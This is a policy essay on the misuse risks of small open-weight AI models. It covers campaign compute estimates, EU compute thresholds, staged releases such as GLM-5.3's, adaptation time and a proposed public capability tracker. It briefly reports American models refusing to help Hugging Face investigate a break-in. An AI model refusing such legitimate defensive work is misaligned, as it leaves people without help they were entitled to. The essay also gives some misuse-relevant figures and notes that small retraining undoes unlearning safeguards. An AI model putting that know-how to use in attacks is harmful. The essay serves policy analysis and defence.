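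Puri broke each campaign into single tasks, such as writing a post or generating an image, and measured what each task demands of Nvidia's V100 chip. The speed an attacker needs is then:

speed = (number of tasks × computation per task) ÷ length of the campaign

The table shows the cases he used. The paces follow from his figures, assuming 75 tokens per post and 300 per email, the midpoints of his ranges.

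| Campaign | Historical case | Output to reproduce | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | botnet around the Brexit referendum | 65,000 posts in two weeks | 4 tokens per second |
| Phishing | Ubiquiti, which lost over $46 million in 2015 | 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks | 2.5 tokens per second |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 | 100,000 images in a month | one image every 26 seconds |
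| Voice cloning | phone fraud reported in 2023 | a live conversation | a reply within 1 to 2 seconds |

Even a machine at the recommended minimum speed of 5 tokens per second could write all the botnet's posts in 11 days. Voice cloning can't be spread over two weeks like this, because the software has to transcribe the victim's words, compose a reply and speak it before the pause sounds odd.

Puri ran many simulated versions of each campaign, varying the length of the messages, the duration and the size of the model. He then extended the range of results tenfold upward, to allow for uncounted work such as researching a victim, and tenfold downward, to allow for more efficient software. For every campaign, much of the range was within the capacity of a single V100 or a single Apple M2 Ultra, and ten V100s could handle even the highest estimates.

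This shows that one person could produce the material, but it doesn't show that the material would fool anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns.

The evidence is strongest for propaganda. Puri cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models. But the study tested single messages, and a real campaign has to run for weeks without being detected by the platform. For phishing, Puri relies on a study in which emails written by Claude 3.5, a closed model, were as persuasive as those written by human experts. He extends the result to small open models because several have overtaken Claude 3.5 in LM Arena's votes, but those votes don't measure skill at deceiving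 employees.

Faked images and voices need even smaller models. In one study Puri cites, people recognised fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered open models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

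Writing was probably never the hardest part of the two text campaigns. The Brexit botnet had 13,000 accounts, and Puri's phishing simulation assumes the attacker already controls the company email accounts. Defenders can't reach a model on someone's laptop, but they can make the other steps of an attack harder. Social networks can check mass registrations, and a company can confirm every unusual payment by calling a number it already has. Calling back works against a cloned voice as well as a forged email.

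### Why compute thresholds miss small models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, a 27-billion-parameter model would exceed that threshold only after about 62 trillion training tokens. Qwen3 8B would have needed about 200 trillion, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would need over 500 trillion. All the models Puri considered fall below the threshold, and it will miss more models as training becomes more efficient.

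The EU AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but the Commission first has to learn that a small model has those capabilities.

Lowering the compute threshold is a poor fix. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so a threshold that covered models like it would have to be more than a hundred times lower and would also cover a great many harmless models.

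Governments can also restrict the chips people use to run models, as US export controls are partly meant to do. Puri tested this idea by estimating the compute that five ordinary jobs need, in TFLOP (trillions of operations).

| Job | Compute in TFLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing | 100 to 1,000 |
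| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |

Puri's figures don't quite support his conclusion that every one of these jobs needs more compute than any of the campaigns. At two operations per parameter per token, the botnet needs between 10,000 and 600,000 TFLOP, depending on the model and the amount of text, which is well above what the first two jobs need. The email figure is too low because his inputs multiply to 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 he gives, but correcting it only raises that job to the botnet's lowest estimate.

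Puri's practical conclusion still holds. A limit low enough to stop the smallest botnet would also stop the car, the protein research and the recommendation system, while the botnet's operator could spread the work over several machines. Puri also argues that using compute limits to keep harmful campaigns small may not prevent harm, because the Brexit botnet was already small and some researchers think it influenced the vote.

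### What a developer can do before release

If compute poorly predicts how dangerous small models are, rules for them have to depend on what the models can do. The developer is the last party that can act on a bad test result before the weights become public.

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models act at an earlier warning sign than developers of closed ones. Because monitoring and account bans can't reduce the risk from an open model, its developer should judge it by the most a well-resourced attacker could get from it after retraining. The threshold also depends on how much harm society can absorb, so the same model might become acceptable once a country has improved its defences.

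The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. But it gives no figure for how much earlier the warning should come, so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

It also sets no hardware tiers, but it distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run a model unmodified to groups with resources like the developer's own. It mentions "single-node compute" for skilled developers, which is the closest it comes to a hardware class. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, but they don't extend the argument to small models, which many more people can run.

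This omission matters in practice because the framework covers only models near the frontier and recommends lighter measures, such as simplified testing, for releases well below it. A 30-billion-parameter model that gained a dangerous ability two years after the first closed model did would get a light check just when the ability reached the most people. In principle, the framework's red lines should still apply to such a model, but a simplified test might not reveal that it had crossed one. Developers could close this gap by fully testing any model likely to lead its memory class in a dangerous ability, however far it trails the frontier.

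Developers can remove hazardous material from the data before training a model, which Tse and colleagues call one of the most durable defences available. By contrast, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some methods that make a trained model forget what it learned. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses but can hardly leave out programming. Even in biology, a user can give the model the missing facts from a library of documents.

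### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, had already faced this choice in August. Axios reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws. It argued that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

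Two weeks is enough time to run a set of tests, but not to fix the flaws the model had found. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and had disclosed only 53 of them when it announced the model. Maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to finish the other 2,383 before the release, and users would still have had to install the updates.

The delay did even less to address the use of models on private machines. GLM-5.3 Flash, which fits on a $9,500 desktop, came out on 26 August, two days before the full model's two-week delay ended. It still has no published results from hacking tests.

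*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date for the restriction. A staged release of open weights, by contrast, ends with the model available to everyone, unless the developer is willing to extend the delay or cancel the release when the tests go badly.

### The lag as preparation time

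AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to act first. The time until models with the same ability can run on an ordinary computer is a second, longer preparation period.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls such periods "adaptation buffers" and considers using them well more realistic than trying to stop the spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly says that limits on compute may affect when an ability spreads but not whether it does. The extra time helps only if people use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the aim of adaptation as reducing the harm an ability causes at a given level of spread.

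A forecast tells defenders when to begin:

latest start = earliest plausible arrival − time the defence takes

Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its oldest systems. The earliest forecast date for a 16 GB laptop to run a model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability was October 2027, so the hospital should have started in April 2026 to be ready by then. If it plans by the latest date, the end of 2029, it can wait until mid-2028. Planning by the earlier date is better, because starting late could be far worse than starting early, and new systems also help against today's attackers.

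| Where the ability exists | Who can use it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models only | the developer's customers | give defenders early access and start the slowest defences |
| The largest open models | groups with servers, and customers of hosting companies | speed up security updates and have hosting companies watch for misuse |
| Machines with 128 or 256 GB | anyone willing to spend several thousand dollars | finish urgent defences and test smaller models often |
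| Machines with 8 to 32 GB | almost anyone, unobserved | rely on checks outside the model, such as those on payments and DNA orders |

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might help people weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a lag of a year or two is too short for a government that starts preparing only once the first model has this ability. The government would need to have DNA order screening and plans for rapid vaccine production in place before then.

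Resilience also takes money and staff, and Puri points out that many firms lack enough of either to defend themselves. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute still argues for resilience over nonproliferation, because nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint while resilience spreads defences across society. For models that already run on laptops, there is little alternative to resilience because the chokepoint is gone.

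### Should governments restrict releases?

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, dozens of technology companies signed a joint letter asking the US government to leave open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open-weight models and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

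The main argument for restriction is that a mistaken release can't be undone, whereas a government that wrongly delays a model can allow it a year later. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders. His example, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, is that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

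But defenders use open models too. When American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, the company used GLM-5.2. Nathan Lambert argues in his Interconnects essay that a country that bans open models gives up its influence over them, because another country will build them instead. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a concentration of power as the clearest argument for openness, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Companies also have a commercial stake in the dispute. Closed-model companies gain when their open rivals face more scrutiny, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open models.

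Most of this dispute is about the largest models, but the trade-off is sharper for small ones. Holding back a model with trillions of parameters mainly affects companies, research groups and well-funded attackers. Holding back a 27-billion-parameter model would prevent unmonitored misuse by anyone with a good computer, but it would also deprive clinics with private records, schools without reliable internet and dissidents of a model they could run. A regulator should therefore restrict a small model only if there is evidence that it passes a threshold for severe harm that the regulator set in advance.

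*Beyond the Binary (2026)* similarly proposes that the degree of openness should depend on demonstrated safety and context. But safety is hard to demonstrate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A regulator that insisted on proof of safety would therefore block every release, but waiting for proof of danger will sometimes mean acting too late. Acting too late is much the worse mistake when the possible harm is a pandemic. Blocking one more model would do very little to prevent most fraud, because existing small models already make it possible.

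Enforcement is another obstacle. Zhang finds that governments recognise restriction as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the US Constitution protects model weights as speech. Many of the best open models come from China, whose government promotes both openness and control and had not decided by August how to balance them, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* A national rule can delay domestic releases but does little to control model files on foreign servers.

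### What a public tracker should report

All of these decisions need current test results, but hardly any exist for small models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* lists better information about the real-world uses and risks of open models as a research objective for the field. A public body such as AISI or CAISI could supply part of it by reporting on each memory class every three months, and sooner after an important release. The table shows the main entries such a report would have had for one class in early December 2026.

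| Item | 32 GB class |
|---|---|
| Example of a new machine | Mac Studio with 36 GB, $2,499 |
| Leaders in general ability | Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini |
| Best known score on written virology questions | 43.5% (Gemma 4 31B), against 22% for experts |
| Biology after retraining by a skilled attacker | no public test |
| Browser exploits (ExploitBench) | no public test |
| Full attack on a company network (The Last Ones) | no public test |
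| Forecast for matching GLM-5.3 Flash | June 2027 to July 2028 |

A missing result must look different from both a pass and a failure. Each result also needs to list the exact model file, its compression and release date, the tools used, the number of attempts, the speed and the margin of error. The forecasts should stay on the page after their dates pass, so readers can see how accurate they were.

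Testers should also state which attacker they are assuming. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A memory class partly reflects an attacker's infrastructure and money, but it doesn't show whether a model helps a complete beginner or only a trained biologist.

Publishing the results would help attackers a little, because they could look up the best hacking model their computer can run instead of trying several. But developers already advertise such scores, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and trying a few free models takes little effort. The prompts, tools and altered weights that testers use to get the highest scores would help attackers far more, so testers should keep those private, along with the test questions.

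More caution makes sense in biology, where a single success could be catastrophic. The tracker could report that a model in the class has passed a threshold without naming the model, and testers could give the details to the developer and health authorities. Outsiders couldn't check a result for an unnamed model, so a second institute should repeat the test before the tracker publishes the result.

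A public ranking might also encourage developers to compete on their models' hacking skill. Reporting only whether a class has passed a threshold, without ranking the models in it, would reduce that incentive. When a class passes a serious hacking threshold, testers could warn software maintainers and hospitals a few weeks before publishing. A much longer delay would help little, because attackers already have the model and can test it themselves.
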